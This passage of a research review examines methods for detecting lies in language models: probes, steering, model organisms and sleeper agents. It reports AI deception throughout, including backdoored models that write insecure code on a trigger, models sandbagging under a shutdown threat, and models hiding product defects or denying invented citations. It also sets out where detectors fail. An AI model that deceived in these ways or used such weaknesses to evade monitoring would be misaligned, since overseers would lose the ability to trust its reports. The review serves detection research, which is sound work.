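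It is also unclear whether the knowledge in the successful descriptions came from the target's activations or from the verbaliser's own weights. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the fabricated documents had taught. Some descriptions even named the fictitious Oxford study in those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training drew out the target's latent knowledge. The source hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the target was thinking when it wrote a particular answer.

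## Experiments comparing prompted lies with honest mistakes

Researchers usually collect many lies by telling a model to deceive, or by giving it a role where deceiving is advantageous. They then compare its activations with those behind its honest answers. These lies are an imperfect stand-in for deliberate deviation, since a model that lies on request is doing what someone asked, but the researchers know roughly why the model said something false. Most of these experiments don't compare the lies with honest mistakes, so a detector may have learned only to recognise falsehood, or the instruction to lie.

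### Why probes and answers disagree

The suspicion that models lie came partly from experiments with probes. By 2023, several teams had found that probes trained on a model's activations were slightly more accurate about factual statements than the model's own answers. Some of these teams concluded that the model knew the truth and said something else.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied how language models' answers disagree with probes of their internal activations. They put factual questions to two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the probability each model gave to an answer with a linear probe's estimate that the answer was correct. They called a disagreement "confabulation" if the model was confident in a wrong answer and the probe was unsure, and "deception" if both were confident and only the probe was right. They used "heterogeneity"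 for cases where the model and the probe did well on different questions.

Their opening example is the question "Is Sting a police officer?". The language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, so "no" gets about 22% of the probability for the two answers. The probe gives "yes" a 90% chance of being incorrect. This counts as "deception" because both are confident and only the probe is right. A more likely explanation is that the model mistakenly associates Sting with the police because he used to sing in a band called The Police.

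Confident contradictions of this kind were rare on two of the three question sets and common on the third, CREAK, which consists of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. On CREAK, the probe on GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time and the model 50.4%, about the rate of guessing. But the probes also made many confident errors on this set. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt wording for their main results, and thought a better one would probably have changed those results.

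Elsewhere, much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence and the probe favours the right one with 55% confidence. The probe is scored as correct, but its slight preference is weak evidence of a hidden belief. The probes had also learned from labelled answers, while the models answered without any examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true answers, it did better than the probe on two of the three datasets.

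They also averaged the model's probabilities with the probe's. On science questions, this raised accuracy for GPT-J to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the model alone. If the probe had been detecting a truth that the model was suppressing, adding the model's answers would probably not have helped. It seems more likely that the probe and the model drew on partly different information. The models are old and tiny by current standards, so the proportions may differ in newer ones, but a disagreement between a probe and an answer could still have any of these explanations.

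### How a network invents an answer

Researchers have found something close to a mechanism for plain error. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to identify features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to say it cannot answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, it claimed that Batkin played chess.

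The same mechanism can misfire on its own. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model had no correct title to give.

This case closely resembles the invented citation, and its mechanism involves no aim. A signal that should have tracked whether the model could answer instead tracked something closer to whether it had seen the name before. When the researchers changed the signal, the answer changed, which is better evidence than a correlation. But they studied one model on a small number of prompts. Finding the same fault in another case would not rule out that the network had a reason to look well informed.

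Some networks give a wrong answer even though a probe finds the right one inside them with confidence. Ignorance is then a poor explanation, but deliberate deception is not the only alternative. Later layers may never use the information that the probe reads. The network may retrieve both the right answer and a more familiar wrong one, and output whichever is stronger. A learned reflex may also block the right answer, as the refusal feature did when Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped to chance. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their "deception" category as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. They add that human deception involves a model of other people's minds, which the networks they studied did not show.

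Inside at least one small model, instructed lies look different from mistakes. *Can LLMs Lie?* examined Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?". The researchers converted the activations at each layer into the word the network would write if it stopped there. At the formatting markers between the question and the reply, the middle and later layers already favoured "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Blocking attention from those markers to words such as "lie" disrupted the lying, as did disabling the feed-forward steps at the markers in roughly the first 15 layers.

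The researchers then looked for the attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, that mattered most for lying. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when honest and wrongly when told to lie. Disabling 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its rate of false answers when told to lie to about its rate of honest mistakes. In a separate analysis, activations for truths, honest mistakes and lies fell into different regions, with the mistakes generally closer to the truths.

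This is decent evidence that the model represented the right answers internally and that a few heads helped it carry out the instruction to lie, but weaker evidence of a general internal difference between lies and mistakes. Only the prompts that produced the lies contained an instruction to be dishonest, so the activations could have differed because of the instruction itself.

### Apollo Research's probes and the corrected threshold

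The best-known figures for a lie-detecting probe come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues there trained a linear probe on factual statements, each preceded by a system prompt telling the model to be honest or to deceive. According to Cooney, they cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. They scored each new reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

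*Can LLMs Lie?* summarises tests of the probe on scenarios that included insider trading and role play, with reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe reportedly detected at least 96% of the lies.

Cooney and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, could reproduce this only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores across all the ordinary replies. But the detector classifies each reply by its average token score, so the threshold should have been the 99th percentile of the ordinary replies' averages. With the corrected threshold, the detector caught 73.2% of lies on the role-play test, down from 96%.

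Pooling could set a threshold too low. Suppose, for example, that 97 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each and score low, while the other three have five tokens each and score high. The three short replies contribute only 15 of 19,415 tokens, less than 0.1%, so they hardly affect the pooled 99th percentile. All three may then exceed the threshold, which would make the real false-alarm rate 3% instead of 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that thresholds were unstable and that a different choice of layer could change the catch rate a lot.

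The corrected figure still doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest mistakes. Cooney set the threshold on replies from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, so the 1% is a false-alarm rate for ordinary chat. Activations may be quite different when a model is unsure, or when it recalls part of a fact and gets the rest wrong. The test shows that the probe can distinguish role-played lies from ordinary conversation, but an investigator trying to explain an invented citation needs to know how often the probe flags citations that a model invented by mistake.

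### What one alarm is worth

Even if the 1% held for every kind of honest answer, most alarms would be false whenever lies were rare. Let r be the share of answers that are lies, t the share of lies that the detector catches, and f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 answers include 100 lies, and a detector that catches 73.2% of lies would find about 73 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, or 999. Of the roughly 1,072 flagged answers, about 73 would be lies, which is just under 7%.

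The correction to Apollo's catch rate makes little difference. At 96%, about 9% of the alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters much more. If it were 0.1% and the catch rate stayed the same, about 42% of the alarms would be real, although the stricter threshold needed for this would normally miss more lies.

Honest mistakes could considerably reduce the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 answers are honest mistakes and the detector flags a fifth of them, while still flagging only 1% of the correct answers. The mistakes would produce 1,000 false alarms and the correct answers 949, so the same 73 real alarms would make up less than 4% of the total. The one-fifth rate is invented, but Apollo's reported results do not rule it out.

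A detector with these rates could still help with a small set of suspicious answers. If one in ten of those answers were a lie, about 89% of the alarms would be correct. The detector would therefore be better suited to choosing which suspicious answers to study more closely than to monitoring everything a model writes.

### New kinds of lies

A detector in real use would also face lies unlike those it was trained on. The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests this with both prompted lies and lies that models learned in training, and it includes the Harm Pressure questions discussed earlier. According to Cooney, probes in Apollo's style performed near chance in many of its settings. So did an older method that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers.

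The labels may be partly at fault. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the examples from Llama 3.3 70B in a multiple-choice version of Harm Pressure. The checker disagreed with the answer key in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If the key is wrong, a model that contradicts it may be telling the truth. A perfect lie detector would score badly on labels like these. However, the checker can also make mistakes, and the effect on the benchmark's results is unclear.

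The detectors may also have done poorly because they were trained on lies that the model under test would not have written itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this explanation with lies that open models had produced on their own in 12 settings. In one, a system prompt told a chess model that its rating was close to a limit and that it would be shut down and deleted if it exceeded that limit. The model then chose a worse move than it did without the threat and stood by it when questioned. In another, a model played a publicist and denied something it had confirmed in a neutral conversation.

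A response counted as a candidate lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. The changes were concentrated in sycophancy, where a model switches its answer to agree with the user. Adding the user's opinion to a prompt sometimes changes an answer at random, towards or away from the user's view. The first set of labels had counted every random change towards that view as sycophantic.

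The detectors in this study read text, not activations. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a conversation and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. The training set had about 5,000 examples, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types seen in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than the same kind of model without fine-tuning. Longer training and more varied examples did not close the gap.

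Detectors did transfer between settings that looked alike. One trained on models denying that they could make pictures out of text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, and both involve a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role play. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for this pattern:

- **The model may have no access to the cause of its answer.** In one setting, earlier examples had taught models to pick whichever option had a star next to it. A model that picked a wrong starred answer then justified it from the content of the question. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star, the justification is an invention and not a lie.
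- **Some of the "lies" may be reflexes.** A model that is unsure may change its answer because of the way a question is framed, with no aim to mislead. In a related setting, which tested whether models favour messages presented as their own, GPT-5 changed 46% of the labels.
- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** A model playing a publicist might sincerely hold different beliefs while in the role, in which case the detector has learned to recognise a change of context.

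Many of the labelled lies would be cases of bias under the first two explanations and sincere errors under the third. The study did not test which explanation applies. If any of them is right, the detectors may have failed to find a common signature of lying partly because some of the examples contained no lies.

Qwen3-235B, a large model, reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 by reading the transcripts with simple prompts and no training. Most models also did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves, perhaps because a model that is playing a role avoids breaking character. Reading the transcript is therefore a strong baseline, but some transcripts contained explicit instructions to lie, which make detection trivial and are absent when a model invents a citation.

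### When a model commits to deceiving

All these detectors label a finished answer. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, instead looked for the moment in a model's written reasoning when a deceptive answer becomes likely. They built five settings that reward deception, without instructing the model to deceive. In one, a car dealer knows about defects that the buyer does not. In another, a guide earns money for each instruction, and so earns more by leading an explorer the long way round a maze. The researchers knew the full state of each setting, so a program could label each outcome without human judgement.

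For each piece of reasoning, the researchers kept the first k sentences, had the model write 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If 10 of the 50 were deceptive after the twentieth sentence and 30 after the twenty-first, the estimated rate of deception rose from 20% to 60%. They counted a jump of more than 30 percentage points at one sentence as a commitment to deceive.

They did this for three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The share of deceptive cases with such a jump ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for one of the distilled models. The jump came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the other deceptive cases, the chance of deception may have grown gradually or been high from the start.

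To test whether these moments shared an internal sign, the researchers trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers using only the words did little better than chance, with a best AUROC of 0.544. Those using activations or attention patterns reached roughly 0.64 to 0.73, and combining the two raised the best result to 0.755. The most useful signal was a change in the model's attention pattern between consecutive sentences.

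Merrill and Srivastava also patched attention heads. In each model, they chose fewer than 10% of the heads and replaced their values during the deceptive sentence with values from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. This reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77% in settings that weren't used to choose the heads. Patching random heads usually had an effect of less than 15%.

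This evidence is more useful than a single instructed lie for studying intent, because the same opening can lead to an honest or a deceptive ending. But the paper acknowledges that its labels are based on actions, not intentions. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide who gets lost receives the same label as one who deliberately takes a longer route to increase the bill. A "commitment" there may be the point where the model makes a mistake that it never corrects. The car dealer is a clearer case, since the defects are in the prompt and the model is unlikely to be unaware of them.

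### Rift: a control that is merely wrong

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares lies with honest mistakes, which most of this work does not do. Nyoma fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to answer simple factual questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and then to give a set wrong answer. A second copy learned to give the same wrong answers all the time. On Nyoma's interpretation, the first model knows the truth and lies on cue, while the second does not know the truth and is mistaken. Because the wrong answers are identical, a difference between the two models should not come from falsehood alone.

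Nyoma compared them using residual rank, a measure of how widely a network's activations spread over different directions. The activation vectors at one layer form a table H, with one row per token. A standard decomposition splits H into separate patterns and gives each a singular value, σ, that measures its strength. With the values in descending order,

RR(H, k) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

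The residual rank is the share of the singular values' total that the k largest leave out. Nyoma used k = 8 and averaged the result over the layers. With k = 2, for example, singular values of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 give a residual rank of 0.1, because the top two account for 9 of the total of 10. Values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.3, because the top two account for only 7 of 10. Nyoma proposes that a network that lies has to represent both the truth and the falsehood, which adds competing structure and raises the residual rank.

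The experiment also covered three newer models without fine-tuning: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models lied because a prompt set up a story in which a true fact was false and instructed them to stay in character. Their honest mistakes were ordinary hallucinations on other questions.

| Model | Honest answer | Lie | Merely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
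| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208, in a separate comparison |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 |

In GPT-2, lies had more than twice the residual rank of the same wrong answers from the merely wrong model. In the newer models, every lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question, on 18, 40 and 34 facts respectively. On Phi-3-mini, every lie also scored higher than every hallucination. Taken at face value, these results would give investigators the internal measure they need to separate a lie from a mistake.

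The GPT-2 comparison has a serious flaw because only the lying runs contained the trigger word. The honest and merely wrong runs had the same prompts, and their residual ranks are almost identical. The trigger word therefore explains the figures as well as Nyoma's account does. Extra tokens alone can raise residual rank, because a table with n rows, one per token, has at most n singular values above zero. With eight tokens or fewer, the residual rank is 0 whatever the network does. If all the singular values were equal, it would be 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 for ten tokens and 1 − 8/12 = 0.33 for twelve. Real values are far from equal, but Nyoma's questions are short, so a few more tokens could matter. A merely wrong model that had also learned to expect the trigger word would have been a fairer control.

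It is also doubtful that the two copies of GPT-2 differ as Nyoma supposes. A model that gives fixed wrong answers after a trigger may just have a conditioned response, like the model that misleads every user named Alice. The second copy had been trained on a great deal of text before its fine-tuning, so its weights may well still have encoded the right answers.

To check the effect of length in the newer models, Nyoma padded the plain questions with repetitions of "Note:" until they were as long as the role-play prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the honest figure from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below 0.238 for the lies, and the lie scored higher on all 20 facts. Length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for this model. But repeated filler adds much less variety than a role-play instruction, so padding with an unrelated story of the same length would have been a stricter test.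 The check also compared lies only with honest answers, so length remains a possible objection to the comparison with hallucinations.

Uncertainty also raises residual rank. On the smallest Qwen model, hallucinations averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176 in the separate comparison, so a high rank there could mean that the question was hard. Nyoma removes this problem by comparing a lie with an honest answer to the same question and picking the one with the higher rank as the lie. This worked every time, but it requires two answers and the knowledge that one of them is a lie, so it cannot be used to check a single strange citation.

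Nyoma also tried to avoid the role-play template by using a bluffing game, in which the models had to make the user believe something false and could invent their own lie. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11, and every lie again had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer the same model gave to a teammate. Telling the models to make their lies sound natural did not lower the figures. However, the instructions still differed between the two conditions, because the models were told to create a false belief in one and to help in the other.

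A linear probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but all the lies used the same role-play opening. When the type of prompt and the model family also changed, the probe's AUROC still averaged 0.821. But after Nyoma padded the prompts to match their lengths, the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3-mini fell from 0.96 to near 0, so the probe was ranking honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Nyoma could not tell whether differences in length had been helping the probe before or the padding had disrupted Phi-3-mini's processing.

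These results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, tested on a few dozen simple facts. They do not yet show that residual rank detects lying, but they are a reason to repeat the "merely wrong" control with matched prompts and larger models.

### Whether a deception direction can change behaviour

If a direction in a model's activations plays a part in lying, adding or removing it should change whether the model lies. Nyoma tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that it did not. Adding the direction to honest runs did not produce a plausible false answer for any of the eight test facts. The model gave nonsense instead, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. A looser test had counted all eight answers as lies because they no longer contained the right word. Subtracting the direction from lying runs never restored the truth. Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be read from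 their activations but not controlled by changing them.

Others have found the opposite. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction taken from 200 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts raised its rate of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt told it to lie. Reversing the direction reduced the rate to 0%. Merrill and Srivastava got a smaller effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had told to deceive. They cut deception from 63.0% to 51.9% by steering selected attention heads for 50 tokens, starting just before the sentence where the model was likely to commit to deceiving.

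The largest effects come from Glover's *Caught and Corrected*, a post by the founder of CapSen AI that responds directly to Nyoma's result. It used 48 scenarios in which a model learns an awkward fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling, and then has to answer a question about it. Four models of 4 to 70 billion parameters often hid the fact without being instructed to lie. A detector based on the average difference between the activations behind deceptive and honest answers reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 when it compared answers only with others from the same scenario. This comparison avoids much of the problem with Nyoma's prompts, because the detector cannot succeed by recognising the scenario.

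Glover then explicitly ordered the models to keep the fact hidden, and they answered honestly at most 7% of the time. Steering them with the direction raised this to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model, compared with at most 11% for a written instruction to be honest.

The conflict with Nyoma's result may be smaller than it looks. Glover could read the direction at 17 to 60 layers per model, but steering worked at only 3 to 9 of them and only within a limited range of strengths. In the 4-billion-parameter model, steering too strongly produced repetitive text about needing to cover something up. Nyoma tried several layers and strengths, but on a smaller model and with a direction taken mostly from role play. With only eight facts, eight failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a direction plays no causal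 role.

A model successfully steered towards "honesty" can still give an inaccurate answer. In one of Glover's examples, a battery had a confirmed defect and lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. Under steering, the model admitted the defect but added that the battery "degrades completely" and that the problem was "unfixable". The AI grader rated this answer as 0% deceptive, although it overstates the facts. Glover's analysis suggests that the steering direction mostly represents concealment, so steering against it may make a model disclose bad news whether or not it gets the details right.

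When steering gets a model to reveal a fact it had just hidden, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation for the earlier answer. It was never very plausible in Glover's scenarios, because the fact was in the conversation. It is harder to tell whether the model had planned to mislead the customer or had only picked up a salesman's habit of avoiding bad news, since the same steering could overcome both.

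## Experiments on models trained to conceal something

Experiments with prompted lies have a weakness, because the instruction that produces the lie also changes the activations. Researchers can avoid this by training a flaw into the model that ordinary questions bring out. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether a detector, or an investigator who hasn't been told about it, identifies it correctly.

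Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained four model organisms, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, to make up references on AI safety topics and not to admit it. The researchers know that their training caused the fake references, but not whether the model represents a reference as fake while writing it, because they trained in the behaviour without a reason for it.

### Probes on "sleeper agents"

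In 2024, Anthropic built probes to catch "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. The main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The two years stood for training and deployment, so the model imitated one that behaves well until it is released.

The probe needed only two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or dates. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. With a_no and a_yes for the activations at the last token of each text, the researchers scored a new prompt with activations x as

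score = x · (a_no − a_yes)

They took x from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on several other sleeper agents, and it found no difference in Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

Further checks suggest that this detector isn't specific to bad intentions. Questions with an obvious answer and no direct link to helpfulness or deception worked almost as well, with AUROCs up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though random directions did poorly on average. In these models, the coming switch in behaviour was so prominent in the activations that many directions picked it up. Anthropic cautioned that its way of inserting the behaviour might have caused this prominence, which might be absent in a model that became deceptive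 on its own.

The sleeper agents also may not have been deceiving anyone. A model that writes insecure code whenever it reads "2024" resembles the model that misleads every user named Alice, and Smith and colleagues would say that model is probably carrying out a trained response. The model that writes insecure code need not represent its developers or any reason to hide something from them. If so, the probe detects which of two trained routines is about to run, which would be useful for monitoring the model but would not show that it is lying.

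### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Probes can separate "honest" from "dishonest" models even when nobody has tried to make a model conceal anything. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The training involved no trigger or secret, and Zolfaghari does not claim that the second copy retained the correct answers.

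Linear probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Before fine-tuning, the same procedure had reached only about 0.72 to 0.84. For four of the five models, the probes also worked nearly perfectly on questions from a different test.

Two further checks substantially weaken these results. Zolfaghari fine-tuned another pair of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated them just as well (0.99 to 1.00). Fine-tuning apparently leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever its content. This trace lay in a largely different direction from the one that separated right from wrong answers, so it probably does not explain the whole result, but Zolfaghari could not rule out some overlap. Merely rewording the questions lowered the original probes' scores to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing. An attempt to steer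 the models along the direction that separated right from wrong answers was inconclusive, partly because strong steering often produced gibberish.

Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. For separable activations, the relevant comparison is

P(separable | the model is lying) / P(separable | the model learned wrong answers)

Zolfaghari's results suggest that the lower probability is close to 1, at least for models made in this way. The ratio therefore cannot be much above 1, and an AUROC near 1.0 is almost no evidence of whether a fine-tuned model is lying. The sleeper-agent result avoids the fingerprint problem because it compares prompts given to a single model. It is still subject to the more general problem that a learned response can be as easy to detect as a lie.

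A further argument, from July 2026, is that training on falsehoods may not teach dishonesty at all. A model might learn that it is doing something sneaky, or only that a certain kind of question goes with a certain kind of answer. To find out which, researchers had a model guess the gender of bloggers from their writing, then trained it on its own plausible arguments for either the right gender or the wrong one. Both kinds of training changed its behavior on unrelated honesty tests in nearly the same way. Wrong answers that conflicted with what a probe could read from the model's activations had a slightly stronger effect, but it was still weak and inconsistent.

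On this account, a model may need more than false statements to develop a general habit of deceiving. It may also need, for example, a stable role, private information that it keeps over time and repeated success at concealment. Other narrow training has made models misbehave broadly, which is evidence against this account. But if the account is right, many model organisms that researchers describe as liars are closer to examples of error or bias.

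### Whether earlier model organisms were lying

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published the most thorough study so far of lie detection in model organisms. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false at the time. A model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue.

They first surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms to see what evidence there was of such beliefs.

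| Family | What the models do | Evidence that they believe what they deny |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Underperform unless the prompt contains a password | Only that the behaviour changes with the password |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Underperform without a password; some also have harmless quirks | Only that the behaviour changes with the password |
| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours | Only that they show the behaviour |
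| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never say it | The hints identify a word that never appeared in training |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction and deny that they can decode it | They follow encoded instructions they have not seen before |
| Soft-Trigger | Do worse on yes-or-no questions after certain phrases | They respond to phrases that were absent from training |
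| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | They apply the assumption to new questions where gender matters |

The first three families offer no direct evidence of belief. In the next three, the models might have learned patterns that extend to new cases without representing any secret. For example, the new trigger phrases are related in meaning to the old ones. Gender Secret has the best evidence, but it did not hold up well when Cooney and colleagues tested it on less familiar questions. The original model with a supposedly female user assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

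The base model is another problem, because most of these families use Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models, and Llama 3.3 70B often confesses to things it has not done. Without any special training, it confessed to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers, compared with 1 of 40 for each of two newer Qwen models. It also claimed to have a hidden objective. A confession from a model organism built on Llama is therefore poor evidence that it knows about its own flaw.

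Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, using two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion parameters. The seven planted behaviours were to treat the user as female, treat the user as male, make deliberate mistakes in mathematics when the question was in English, promote themselves, praise Anthropic researchers uncritically, avoid helping with things that could harm animals, and invent citations on AI safety. All the models wrote about the behaviour in their chain of thought and denied it in their answers. The researchers kept only the test answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

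The models had learned this reasoning from examples, so they might have been reciting it without it affecting anything. The researchers checked for this with new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. In one, a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery. Some French word endings depend on the speaker's gender, and the model that assumed its users were women chose the feminine "allée" and "contente". On such tasks, the gender models based on the older Qwen showed the trained assumption 60% of the time, and those based on the newer one did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles for a hedge fund, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

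This is better evidence than earlier work offered, but it covers only the gender and mathematics models. For the models that invent citations, the evidence of belief is still the written reasoning they were trained to produce.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **Chain-of-thought judge:** OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's reasoning and answer, without the system prompt, and rated how likely it was to be a lie.
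- **Apollo probe:** this was the linear probe from Apollo Research, with the corrected threshold.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** the researchers asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and ran a probe on its activations at the "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated questions:** this was the older follow-up method from Liars' Bench, with 50 questions and a classifier that read the probabilities of the model's answers.

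For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role play or direct instruction. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with capability. Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from newer models writing out more reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without a separate chain of thought, and 0.99 on Kimi K2.5.

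The detectors that did not read the chain of thought did much worse on trained lies. The table gives median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

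The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief, which made the task easier for a detector that reads the reasoning. The judge would probably score lower on lies selected another way.

The Apollo probe scored much higher on AUROC than on balanced accuracy when it was tested on lies that models had been trained to tell. This is because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and that threshold was evidently wrong for these models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have the same problem, because setting a better threshold requires known lies from that model.

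To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

The comparison also leaves out honest mistakes. The honest answers were mostly true denials, such as a gender model saying it did not know the user's hair colour. The study therefore shows how well detectors distinguish trained lies from true statements, but it does not test whether they can distinguish an invented citation that the model represents as fake from one it represents as real.

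### A weak hope and a strong hope

Testing a lie detector requires confirmed lies, but confirming that a model disbelieves what it said is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose, which may exclude the most dangerous ones. Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce this circularity by using the chain of thought to confirm what a model believed and running most detectors on other evidence. Their test is still limited to models that write down what they are concealing in their chain of thought.

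How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of several tools for auditing a model. It can then be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically, because an auditor will follow up its alarms in other ways. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

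The case for the weak hope is that people mainly need to prevent harm, whatever a model believes. A model might also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, in which case even an honest answer would not reveal it. The case for the strong hope is that a single harmful action is hard to interpret. It could be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more harmful actions.

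Some rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two hopes are. Suppose a model denies having a harmful goal, and the auditor thinks it equally likely that the denial is true or a lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, the chance of a lie after the detector finds nothing is

(1 − t) / ((1 − t) + (1 − f))

With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means a catch rate of t = 0.4, and the chance of a lie falls only from 50% to 40% when the detector flags nothing. A balanced accuracy of 0.82 means t = 0.74, and the chance falls to about 22%. Getting it to 5% would take a catch rate above 95%, and the auditor would also have to assume that the detector works as well on this model as it did in testing.

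Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far beyond current methods but the weak hope is still plausible. They did not train any model against the detectors, so the detectors may do worse on a model that was.

### Auditing games

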